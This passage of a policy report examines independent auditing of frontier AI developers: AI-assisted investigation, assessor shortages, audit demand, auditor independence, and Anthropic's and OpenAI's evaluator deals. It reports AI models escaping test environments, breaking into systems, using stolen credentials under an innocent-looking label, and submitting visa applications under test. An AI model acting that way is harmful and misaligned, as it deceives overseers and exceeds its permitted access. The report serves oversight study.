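The method suits evaluators whose questions are too sensitive to share. A government institute could, for example, test a private model with classified questions about weapons without showing them to the developer. The method is much less useful to an auditor who wants to know whether managers ignored a warning, because that requires interviews and internal records. Enclaves can also help prove which version of a model is running, which the workshop summary describes as feasible and commercially useful. The carmaker could then confirm that its assistant still runs on the model the auditor tested,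 without paying for another audit.

### How much of the work AI can do

The three investigators could not have finished the Hugging Face investigation in six days without AI. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and the investigators had about 1,300 records to review, many of them millions of words long. Each person would have had to read about 72 records a day. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI provided $400,000 in free credits for this, or about $22,000 per investigator per day on site.

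The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow. One agent missed a large amount of data for a chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of records. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, wrote that the agents' reports were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported. METR thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

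The choice of model was also awkward, because about 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. One described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change under an innocent-sounding label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no case of an analysis agent lying, but they weren't confident they would have detected one.

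An auditor could reduce this risk by having another company's model repeat the analysis. The audited developer would have to let a competitor's system read its confidential records, and it may refuse unless something like a secure enclave protects them. An auditor could also plant known faults in the records and count how many the AI finds. This would give readers of the audit an error rate, though only for faults of that kind.

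AI can save the most labour where a person can check its answer quickly. For example, if it reports that a developer skipped a promised test, the auditor can look for the missing result. A report that nothing suspicious happened in a thousand records is harder to check, because the auditor can only sample the records or trust the AI. People still have to question staff, decide what evidence would change their minds and take responsibility for the conclusion.

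Suppose that half of the 24 person-months in an assessment go on reading records and running tests, and AI cuts those 12 person-months to three, including the time people spend checking its work. The whole assessment would then take 15 person-months. Carrying out four assessments a year at each of six companies would require 30 specialists instead of 48 if they worked on assessments full-time. If they spent a more realistic 60% of their time on assessments, it would require 50 instead of 80. More reliable models would need less checking and could save more time.

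However, AI also increases the amount of material auditors have to examine. Three people could have read the messages of a dozen human hackers without AI's help. As developers hand more of their own research to agents, auditors may need better AI just to keep up.

### Shortages that followed legal requirements

The Pentagon's cybersecurity certification programme for defence contractors, CMMC, shows what can happen when a legal requirement arrives before there are enough qualified assessors. In its 2024 rule, the Pentagon estimated that about 76,600 companies would need an outside assessment. Because certificates are valid for three years, that means about 25,500 assessments a year. The 103 authorised organisations would each have to complete almost 250 a year, or about one every working day, and experts warned of long waits.

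The European Union had a similar problem with medical devices. Manufacturers of many devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products. Stricter rules took effect in May 2021, and notified bodies had to requalify before issuing certificates under them. By October 2022, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and received only 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission's proposal to give them more time. At the start of 2023, 36 bodies had qualified, and more than 20,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024. To keep devices on the market, the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device.

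Frontier AI has far fewer companies to assess than CMMC does, so a queue of thousands is unlikely. But AI auditors are harder to train. CMMC assessors check most contractors against 110 published security requirements, which a newcomer can study, while no comparable list exists for deciding whether a model is deceiving its developer.

The extension for medical devices also delayed some of the work expected by any notified body that had hired early to meet the original deadline. If evaluators think lawmakers will postpone AI audits whenever auditors are scarce, they have less reason to hire in advance, which makes a shortage more likely.

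The EU AI Act relies on notified bodies to check some high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices and some that identify people by their faces. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cited missing technical standards and delays in designating these bodies.

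These bodies will not audit frontier developers, because the Act handles general-purpose models separately. But they will need people who understand machine learning, so they will compete with evaluators for staff. For AI in medical devices, the work will fall to the notified bodies that were already short of capacity.

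## Do buyers come without a law, and does a law bring real audits?

An evaluator that hires staff before it has customers needs to estimate demand. The British government valued the country's AI assurance market at about £1.01 billion in 2024 and thinks it could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035. Britain had no general law requiring AI audits when the government published these figures, so they seem to show that buyers come without one.

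### What the British figures count

The figures come from a study that DSIT commissioned from Frontier Economics. The 524 firms are 84 specialists in AI assurance, 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 companies that use AI and check it in-house. The £1.01 billion is gross value added, which is roughly a firm's sales minus what it buys from other businesses. According to DSIT, the specialists contribute about £0.36 billion of this, or £4.3 million each on average.

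The study gives no figure for independent safety testing of advanced models, but the amount is probably tiny. The specialists' main customers are in finance, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. The UK government acknowledges that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. The count also leaves out non-profits, which do much of the private testing of frontier models. METR received $13.6 million in total contributions in 2024, about 1% of the British total.

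The forecasts depend on strong assumptions. Frontier Economics estimated that the market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at a similar rate to the previous five years, which works out at about 18.5% a year. Reaching £18.8 billion would take about 30% a year for 11 years, which the government expects only if Britain overcomes the barriers to widespread AI use. It isn't clear whether £18.8 billion is a minimum or a maximum. The roadmap of 3 September 2025 says "over" £18.8 billion, while the minister's statement that day, in UK Parliament's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), says "as much as".

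British demand also depends partly on the law. DSIT cites research from the DRCF, a forum of British regulators, that suggests more British customers are looking to foreign rules, such as the EU AI Act and New York City's law on hiring tools, when they buy assurance. The £1.01 billion therefore shows that companies will pay for help with AI risks, but not how much they would pay if no government anywhere required it.

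### From the summer incidents to the December deadline

Events in 2026 are a more direct test of whether frontier developers will voluntarily accept outside auditors. METR examined four developers' internal models early in the year, but outside assessors did not yet have a lasting role inside these companies.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment, and the break-in at Hugging Face became public. That led Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July it reported the first three break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident involving an Anthropic model on 4 August.

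Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) says that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after the three incidents. Anthropic then asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new practices, including live monitoring and, by default, no internet access. This was a reasonable precaution, since the incidents had occurred in an outside partner's test environment. Anthropic also planned an independent review by METR.

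The larger promises came in September. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of advanced models and pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. According to CNBC, researchers had recently left Anthropic and voiced concerns about existential threats from AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators similar access.

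On 18 September Anthropic chose Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Their combined spending would be about $400 million a year, more than ten times the cost of 80 specialists at AVERI's planned spending per person. This is only an expectation, and neither company has said how much of the money will pay for evaluations of Anthropic itself. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking for evaluators that are "meaningfully independent" of the companies they assess, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

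President Trump, who had previously called fears of AI catastrophe "a hoax", signed the White House accord with industry leaders on 29 September. Elections were five weeks away, and Eastland cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter controls on AI. The accord calls for four layers of checks:

- The company monitors its models for dangers such as cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and unintended access to computer systems.
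- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure that managers fix problems.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review points out that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no testing methods and no duty to publish the results.

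More incidents kept up the pressure. A State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications while under test. This prompted the first action by the White House's AI task force, as Gold reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). On 15 October Anthropic announced it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. OpenAI named its four outside assessors on 16 November. California sued OpenAI the same week over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

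On 3 December the White House announced dates for the accord's commitments. According to Reuters, the six companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December.

### Who had an auditor by early December

Anthropic and OpenAI had outside assessors in place or under contract. The other four companies do not appear to have named an auditor under the accord, though they still had more than three weeks to do so and may have been negotiating privately.

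| Company | Outside assessors announced by early December 2026 | Earlier outside checks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR, SecureBio, Accenture | METR reviewed its risk reports and internal models |
| OpenAI | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire | METR examined its internal models and, with Redwood Research, the Hugging Face break-in |
| Google | None known | METR examined its internal models, and AVERI tested a small commercial one |
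| Meta | None known | METR examined its internal models |
| Nvidia | None known | None known |
| SpaceX | None known | None known |

Even the two leaders, Anthropic and OpenAI, have not clearly done everything the accord describes. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, which goes beyond the accord. But OpenAI's first phase focuses on misaligned behaviour and doesn't cover biological or chemical threats, although SecureBio had briefly tested one OpenAI model before its release. According to ITPro, Goodfire's work is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to consulting than to an audit.

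The December deadline is also easy to meet without an audit. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies don't have to put minimum standards for their controls in place until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring someone to check them. A company could therefore keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December, before anyone had agreed what the auditor would examine.

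### What changed the developers' minds

No large customer is publicly known to have refused a frontier model because its developer lacked an embedded evaluator. Anthropic and OpenAI made their promises within about two months of disclosing serious incidents. This is good evidence that the incidents created demand that ordinary sales had not.

A comparison of the six companies supports the same conclusion. All six signed the accord and faced the same public, but the two with the most prominent incidents acted first. Other explanations are possible, because both companies already had close ties to evaluators before the accord and had already promised to use them. Nvidia mainly sells chips, so it may have had less reason to build such ties.

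The political pressure included the threat of compulsory audits. Illinois had enacted its audit requirement in July, members of Congress had introduced the FRONTIER Act the same month, and California was regulating auditors. Eastland describes the accord as an attempt to avoid new government rules. A developer that volunteers under this pressure may be trying to influence a future law or make it seem unnecessary, so we can't tell from the events of 2026 what developers would have done with no prospect of legislation.

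Commentators disagree about how much choice OpenAI had. ITPro concludes that political pressure forced it to act, while thezvi writes that nobody was forcing it to do anything. OpenAI said its assessments supported its commitments under the accord. No official could have compelled it to admit the four organisations in November, but refusing would have been awkward while it faced a lawsuit and had a public promise to keep.

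OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, wrote in September that the company would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments. If customers strongly favored audited companies, OpenAI would have less reason to want a law that made its rivals buy audits too.

Developers can also deliver less than they promised under pressure. Altman had spoken of "employee-like access", but nine weeks later researchers told Boise State Public Radio that OpenAI's programme was far more limited. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. It may do so, but a developer has less reason to make concessions once public attention has moved on.

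### How SOC 2 spread

Customers have helped create a large audit market before. For a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines how a service company, such as a cloud software supplier, protects its customers' data. American law does not generally require these reports, but a start-up that wants to sell software to a bank often needs one because the bank's security team asks for it before the bank signs a contract.

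The history of SOC 2 does involve a law, though. In 1992 the AICPA, an accountants' professional body, issued a standard called SAS 70 for checking contractors whose work affected their clients' accounts, such as payroll firms. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. Their auditors then needed evidence about those contractors, and SAS 70 reports became common. Suppliers began to advertise the reports as proof of good security, which SAS 70 was not designed to provide. The AICPA introduced SOC 2 in 2011 as a more suitable report.

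Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the supplier can add other subjects, such as privacy. For a Type 1 report, the auditor examines whether the supplier's controls are suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, often three to 12 months, and lists the tests and any failures.

Several conditions helped SOC 2 spread. Customers could lose data if a supplier was careless, and they could usually buy from a competitor instead. One report could cover much of what 50 customers wanted to know, so suppliers recovered the cost through easier sales. Licensed accounting firms with professional rules already existed, so customers did not have to wait for a new profession to develop. Some of the most demanding customers, including banks, had regulators who expected them to check their suppliers.

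It is harder to tell whether the reports have made companies more secure. Preparing for a first report probably helps a young company, because it has to assign responsibility for basic tasks such as closing the accounts of departing staff. But the reports are usually confidential, and careful companies may be more likely to buy them, so simply comparing breaches at companies with and without reports would not isolate the reports' effect.

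They can also become a formality. The supplier decides which system the report covers and designs its own controls. A customer may check only that a report exists, not whether it covers the right product or lists failures. A supplier with such customers has little reason to pay for a more thorough auditor, and software that gathers evidence automatically can make a routine report even cheaper.

Even honest testing misses things. If a supplier fails to close 2% of departing employees' accounts and the auditor checks 25 departures at random, the auditor has about a 60% chance of finding no failures. Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, had SOC 2 reports when an intruder used a stolen credential to enter its customer support system in 2023. The breach shows that customers should not treat a SOC 2 report as a guarantee, though it does not make the reports worthless.

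The carmaker buying an assistant from a small software supplier is in much the same position as the bank. It will suffer if the product distracts drivers, it can choose another supplier, and it can read the report. The AICPA and AIUC are trying to extend this kind of demand to AI agents with a joint certification. Customers of frontier developers have fewer alternatives and would bear less of the harm from the worst dangers. So SOC 2 is a promising precedent for testing AI products but a weak one for auditing frontier developers.

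### New York City's hiring law

New York City required audits by law, but the results were disappointing. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs or promotions. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and give candidates in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

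The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and of different racial and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75. As a rule of thumb, American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as possible evidence of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, though the employer might lose a discrimination lawsuit.

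In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested how the law worked from a job applicant's point of view. 155 student investigators looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that their tools fell outside the city's definition, which covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement. Under the city's rules, an employer that gives a tool's score the same weight as an interview can conclude that the tool isn't covered, because the score doesn't outweigh every other factor. Outsiders can't see how employers weigh the scores. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where a missing audit could mean either that the employer is breaking the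 law or that the law doesn't apply.

Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with lower ratios also had a reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law did not cover it, because publishing those ratios could help a rejected applicant sue. The fine for not publishing was at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, although each day of use could count as a separate violation.

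*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners involved with the law. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and software suppliers, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The legal duty to buy audits created some work for auditors but didn't give them reliable access to data.

Enforcement was also weak. The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that the city's consumer and worker protection department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two between July 2023 and June 2025. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about the hiring tools, 75% of the calls did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least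 17 potential cases among the same companies.

Applicants were unlikely to complain more often, because a rejected candidate usually can't tell that software made the difference. This makes a law that depends on complaints less effective.

Illinois has avoided part of this problem. Its audit requirement applies to developers above set thresholds for computing power and revenue, which are harder to reinterpret than the importance of a score in a hiring decision. So few companies meet these thresholds that the attorney general can notice a missing report. But the law still lets developers write their own frameworks, which is a weakness.

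### When demand buys careful work

A buyer gets careful checks only if someone can recognise poor work and has a reason to reject it. A law does not guarantee either condition, and customers sometimes meet both without one.

| Source of demand | More likely to buy careful checks when | More likely to buy cheap ones when |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | They would bear the losses, read the full report and can change supplier | They only need a report on file, or have few other suppliers |
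| Insurers | They would pay a large share of the losses that the audit could prevent | Their payouts are capped at a low level, or they cannot judge the tests |
| Public agencies | Skilled staff review the audit before the agency depends on the product | Staff already rely on the product and nobody can realistically reject it |
| Incidents and political pressure | The company commits to a scope, an evaluator and a finishing date while the public is watching | The promise is only to hire someone, and the company settles the terms later |
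| Law | The state decides who is covered and what auditors must check, then looks for violations itself | Companies can exempt themselves or write an easy standard, and officials wait for complaints |

These sources of demand can also make up for one another's weaknesses. The carmaker's engineers could read the audit summary that Illinois will require for the model their assistant runs on, and ask the developer about anything the auditor did not check. If enough large customers did the same, a developer that had satisfied the law with a superficial audit could still lose business.

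## Who should pay the auditor, and on what terms

Under the auditee-pays model, the company under audit chooses the auditor and pays for the work. Most financial audits, SOC 2 reports and AIUC-1 certificates work this way. The arrangement is convenient because the company has the money and usually wants the report, but it also lets the company reward an auditor for finding nothing wrong. A customer who reads an audit summary should therefore ask who chose and paid the auditor.

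### How the client's money bends an audit

A developer that interviews several auditors can hire the one with the narrowest tests or the most lenient reputation. Auditors notice which of their competitors win contracts, so they are under pressure to be lenient before an audit begins, even if the developer never asks for a false report.

The hope of repeat business also pushes auditors toward leniency. Suresh Venkatasubramanian described the auditor's worry to CNBC as "Is my business going to dry up?" Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor makes $300,000 profit on each audit and expects four more from a satisfied client. A harsh report puts $1.2 million of future profit at risk. A lenient report costs the auditor nothing unless someone discovers what it missed. If the chance of discovery is 5% and the auditor would then lose $10 million in business, the expected cost of leniency is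 $500,000. That is less than the $1.2 million a harsh report puts at risk, so the auditor has a financial incentive to be lenient.

Credit ratings offer some evidence that this happens. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

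Changing who pays the auditor solves only part of the problem, because the developer also decides what the auditor may see and often what it may publish. Even an unpaid evaluator needs the developer's permission for access and would like to be given access again.

### Corporate auditing before and after Enron

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen could have lost both fees by challenging Enron's accounts. Together the fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who handled the account depended on Enron far more than the firm did.

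Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had destroyed Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but Andersen had stopped auditing public companies in 2002.

Until then, American auditors had largely policed themselves. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 changed the terms on which they work for listed companies:

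- A committee of independent directors, instead of the managers, hires the auditor, sets its fee and oversees its work.
- The auditor may not sell the same client most kinds of consulting.
- The partner in charge has to hand over the account after five years.
- A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit in the previous year.
- A new regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from the work.

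But the company still pays, and it can keep the same audit firm indefinitely. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress left that requirement out. In 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to stop the PCAOB from imposing one, but the bill did not become law.

Inspections have exposed bad audits but have not eliminated them. PCAOB inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The share among all audits is probably lower, because inspectors pick many audits that look risky. Some of the failures also happened because the auditor lacked skill or time, not because it wanted to please the client.

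An AI developer could use a committee of independent directors, as companies do for financial audits, and the White House accord already asks for one to oversee auditors' reports. But directors have less reason to want a demanding auditor in AI safety than in accounting. They are supposed to protect shareholders, who are cheated when accounts are false. A dangerous model may mostly harm other people, while a harsh report on it could delay a product and cost shareholders money.

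### The Gujarat experiment

Sarbanes-Oxley applied to all listed companies at once, which makes its effect hard to measure. Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test a bolder reform in a randomised experiment.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to hold technical qualifications and renew their certification every two years, and barred firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off an auditor that filed inaccurate reports.

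The system still produced poor information. Plants reported paying an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper one cost around $800 at a typical textile plant. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat over two years, 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put about half of them under new rules and left the rest as a control group. The new rules had four parts:

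1. **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. **Central payment.** A common pool of money raised for the study paid every auditor the same fee, about $900. That covered the cost of the measurements and a small profit.
3. **Re-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings, chosen at random. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. Auditors knew about the 20% chance but not which plants the colleges would visit.
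4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700. The average stayed at $900.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked plants in the control group, without warning the auditors. For particulates, the fine solids in boiler smoke, control auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, but the colleges found that only 41% did. The auditors reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspiciously good, while the colleges found 19% in that range.

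Across all the pollutants, about 29% of control readings falsely showed compliance, compared with about 5% under the new rules. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported higher pollution at the plants with the new rules. So the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers surveyed both groups of plants and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. They had the most to fear from an honest report because the regulator saved its worst penalties for them. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

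The experiment cannot show which of the four parts mattered most, because every plant in the reformed group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depended on one another. A higher fee without re-checks would leave room for bribes, and re-checks would do less if plants could still choose a lenient auditor. Other evidence from the study suggests that pay for accuracy had its own effect. The higher fee alone is an unlikely explanation, since doing the work properly added about $520 to an auditor's costs, while the fee rose by only $420 on average.

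### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, but the incentives in Gujarat are close to those in the invented example above. When the auditor is assigned, its $1.2 million in future profit no longer depends on pleasing the client. If a second team also re-checks one audit in five and always detects leniency, the expected cost of a lenient report rises from $500,000 to at least $2 million.

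A register of AI auditors could fail in the same way as Gujarat's old safeguards. Certification, rotation and the threat of being struck off did not stop auditors there from filing false reports, because plants still chose and paid them and hardly anyone checked the readings. A very low price is also a warning sign, since a developer that pays $200,000 for work that should cost $1 million has probably not bought an AAL-2 audit, whatever the report's title.

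Random assignment is harder when auditors are scarce. In its first year the experiment drew on 42 audit firms that did broadly similar work. Only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier developer, and they have different specialities, so a lottery might assign experts on deception to study biological weapons. A public body could instead keep a short list of evaluators for each subject and rotate the work among them. That would still take the choice away from developers, though it would give a few evaluators great influence. AFP reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has welcomed embedded evaluators but cautioned that a handful of entities should not control oversight.

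AI audits are also harder to re-check. An engineer can measure the smoke from a boiler again and compare the number with a legal limit, but two honest teams can disagree about whether a model is deceptive. The second team may also have to come from the same small group of experts as the first, whereas the colleges in Gujarat were a separate class of auditors that would never compete for the plants in the study.

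Paying auditors for accuracy could backfire. If they earn more when a second team agrees with them, they have a reason to report what they expect the other team to say and leave out surprising findings. A safer approach would be to hide known faults in a test model and pay auditors for each one they find, although this would measure only their skill at finding faults of that kind.

The largest difference between the Gujarat experiment and AI auditing is access. Gujarat's auditors could take a sample from a chimney in a day, and the experiment did not have to deal with plants that hid chimneys. An AI developer that pays into a central fund but still chooses which records to show would keep much of its influence over the audit. Gujarat's plants also faced a regulator that could shut them down.

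### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with Accenture follows the auditee-pays model. Anthropic announced that it would pay Accenture directly, but said in the same statement that money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic had proposed such funding in June, according to the Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. The agreement is not exclusive, so Accenture can evaluate other developers and Anthropic can bring in other evaluators.

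Anthropic promises Accenture access comparable to an employee's. Evaluators are to observe models during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, speak directly to staff, and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic said in September that many details were undecided, and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

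Accenture also does a lot of other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a partnership in which the two companies formed a joint business group to sell Claude-based services and Accenture agreed to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. Dario Amodei said that tens of thousands of Accenture developers would use Claude Code, a programming tool, in the tool's largest deployment so far. A finding that Claude was dangerous could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

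Sarbanes-Oxley restricted consulting for audit clients to remove this kind of conflict from accounting. The conflict also appears to breach a condition in the letter that more than 100 AI researchers signed on the day of the announcement. According to AFP, the letter said evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies.

Some arguments favor Accenture, but its size does not guarantee its independence. As a large customer, it has its own reasons to want Claude to be safe, and it could survive the loss of Anthropic's fees more easily than a small specialist could. It also has interests in both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, with which it struck a similar partnership a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). But Andersen could also have survived without Enron, and the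 people working on the Enron account were still not independent.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI chose specialist organisations with fewer obvious commercial ties, but gave them narrower terms. The table compares these with Accenture's.

| Assessor | Payment | Access | Choice of staff | Control of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic pays directly | Comparable to an employee's, with details undecided in September | Evaluators can speak directly to employees. No selection rules known | Can report incidents. No settled reporting rules |
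| Apollo Research at OpenAI | No fee known | Code, training data and checkpoints for agreed models, periods and claims | OpenAI selects the employees. Apollo can suggest names | Two public reports, after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| METR at OpenAI | METR takes no company money but uses free AI services | Checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from one training run | No detailed terms known | Can publish after OpenAI redacts confidential material |
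| Transluce at OpenAI | No fee known | Selected models, alignment tests, results and safety documents | OpenAI approves the researchers it can consult | Cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | No fee known | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, to monitor training | No detailed terms known | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some lessons |

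OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, published a year earlier, describes the company's general terms for outside testers. According to Stan Ventures' summary, assessors can receive funding or subsidised computing that does not depend on their results, and OpenAI reviews drafts before publication. Paying the same fee whatever the results removes the most direct incentive to report favourable ones, but assessors who hope for another contract still have a reason to please OpenAI.

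Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would endanger security or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because it is unfavourable. The same principle applies to redactions. Apollo's announcement, quoted by thezvi, says that OpenAI can remove evidence behind a conclusion, and that Apollo can then explain how the gap affects readers' ability to judge that conclusion.

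The rule for conversations is stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers switched off a safety monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and say how it limits the conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not what. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but also gives it considerable control over evidence that exists only in people's memories.

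METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within the selected training run. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope. Transluce's first assessment covers the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. A follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 is meant to give Transluce wider access and information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

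### "Employee-like access"

Critics have compared these terms with Sam Altman's September promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of the assessors' teams.

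thezvi identifies a more basic omission. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. The assessments may still find important faults in the models, but a reader should not treat them as an audit of the company.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, CNBC reported. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees now have cause to hesitate before volunteering information.

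OpenAI replies that it gives assessors deep access where it matters. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that they would get some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they matter most for checking key safety claims. OpenAI also expects to widen the arrangements. A limited scope is defensible for a first attempt, but it would be harder to defend the same limits in a second round.

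METR's work at Anthropic could avoid the main weaknesses of both approaches. In September the two were discussing a pilot that METR would fund itself, according to AFP, and in October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. If METR and Accenture examine some of the same questions at Anthropic, outsiders will have a rare chance to see whether the paid evaluator is more lenient. Anthropic could make that comparison more useful by giving both the same evidence.

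### Refusing the company's money

METR is funded by donations and a small public contract. It accepts no payment from AI companies and no donations made or directed by people who work at frontier developers. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to disclose in its assessments any conflict it cannot remove. AVERI has a similar rule against cash from frontier companies and their executives, according to MINT Research.

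Both organisations accept free use of AI models. AVERI receives it from six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Evaluators need to run the models they study, so some free use is hard to avoid. But it can be valuable; the investigators at OpenAI used $400,000 worth in six days. A developer that could withdraw this support after a critical report would have some of the influence of a paying client. A contract could prevent this by fixing the amount in advance.

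Donor funding doesn't settle every doubt about independence either. AFP reported that David Sacks and other critics have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Much of the private money available for AI safety comes from people who know, or have invested in, the companies being examined. Philanthropy works well for research and for a few investigations that no customer would fund, but it is an unreliable way to fund audits that a law requires every year.

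### Paying without choosing

Miles Brundage has suggested another option, according to MINT Research, in which developers pay for the audit but don't choose the auditor. He is most confident that the industry needs some explicit policy, because without one it may drift into relying on companies' money and weak standards, as he thinks happened in financial auditing.

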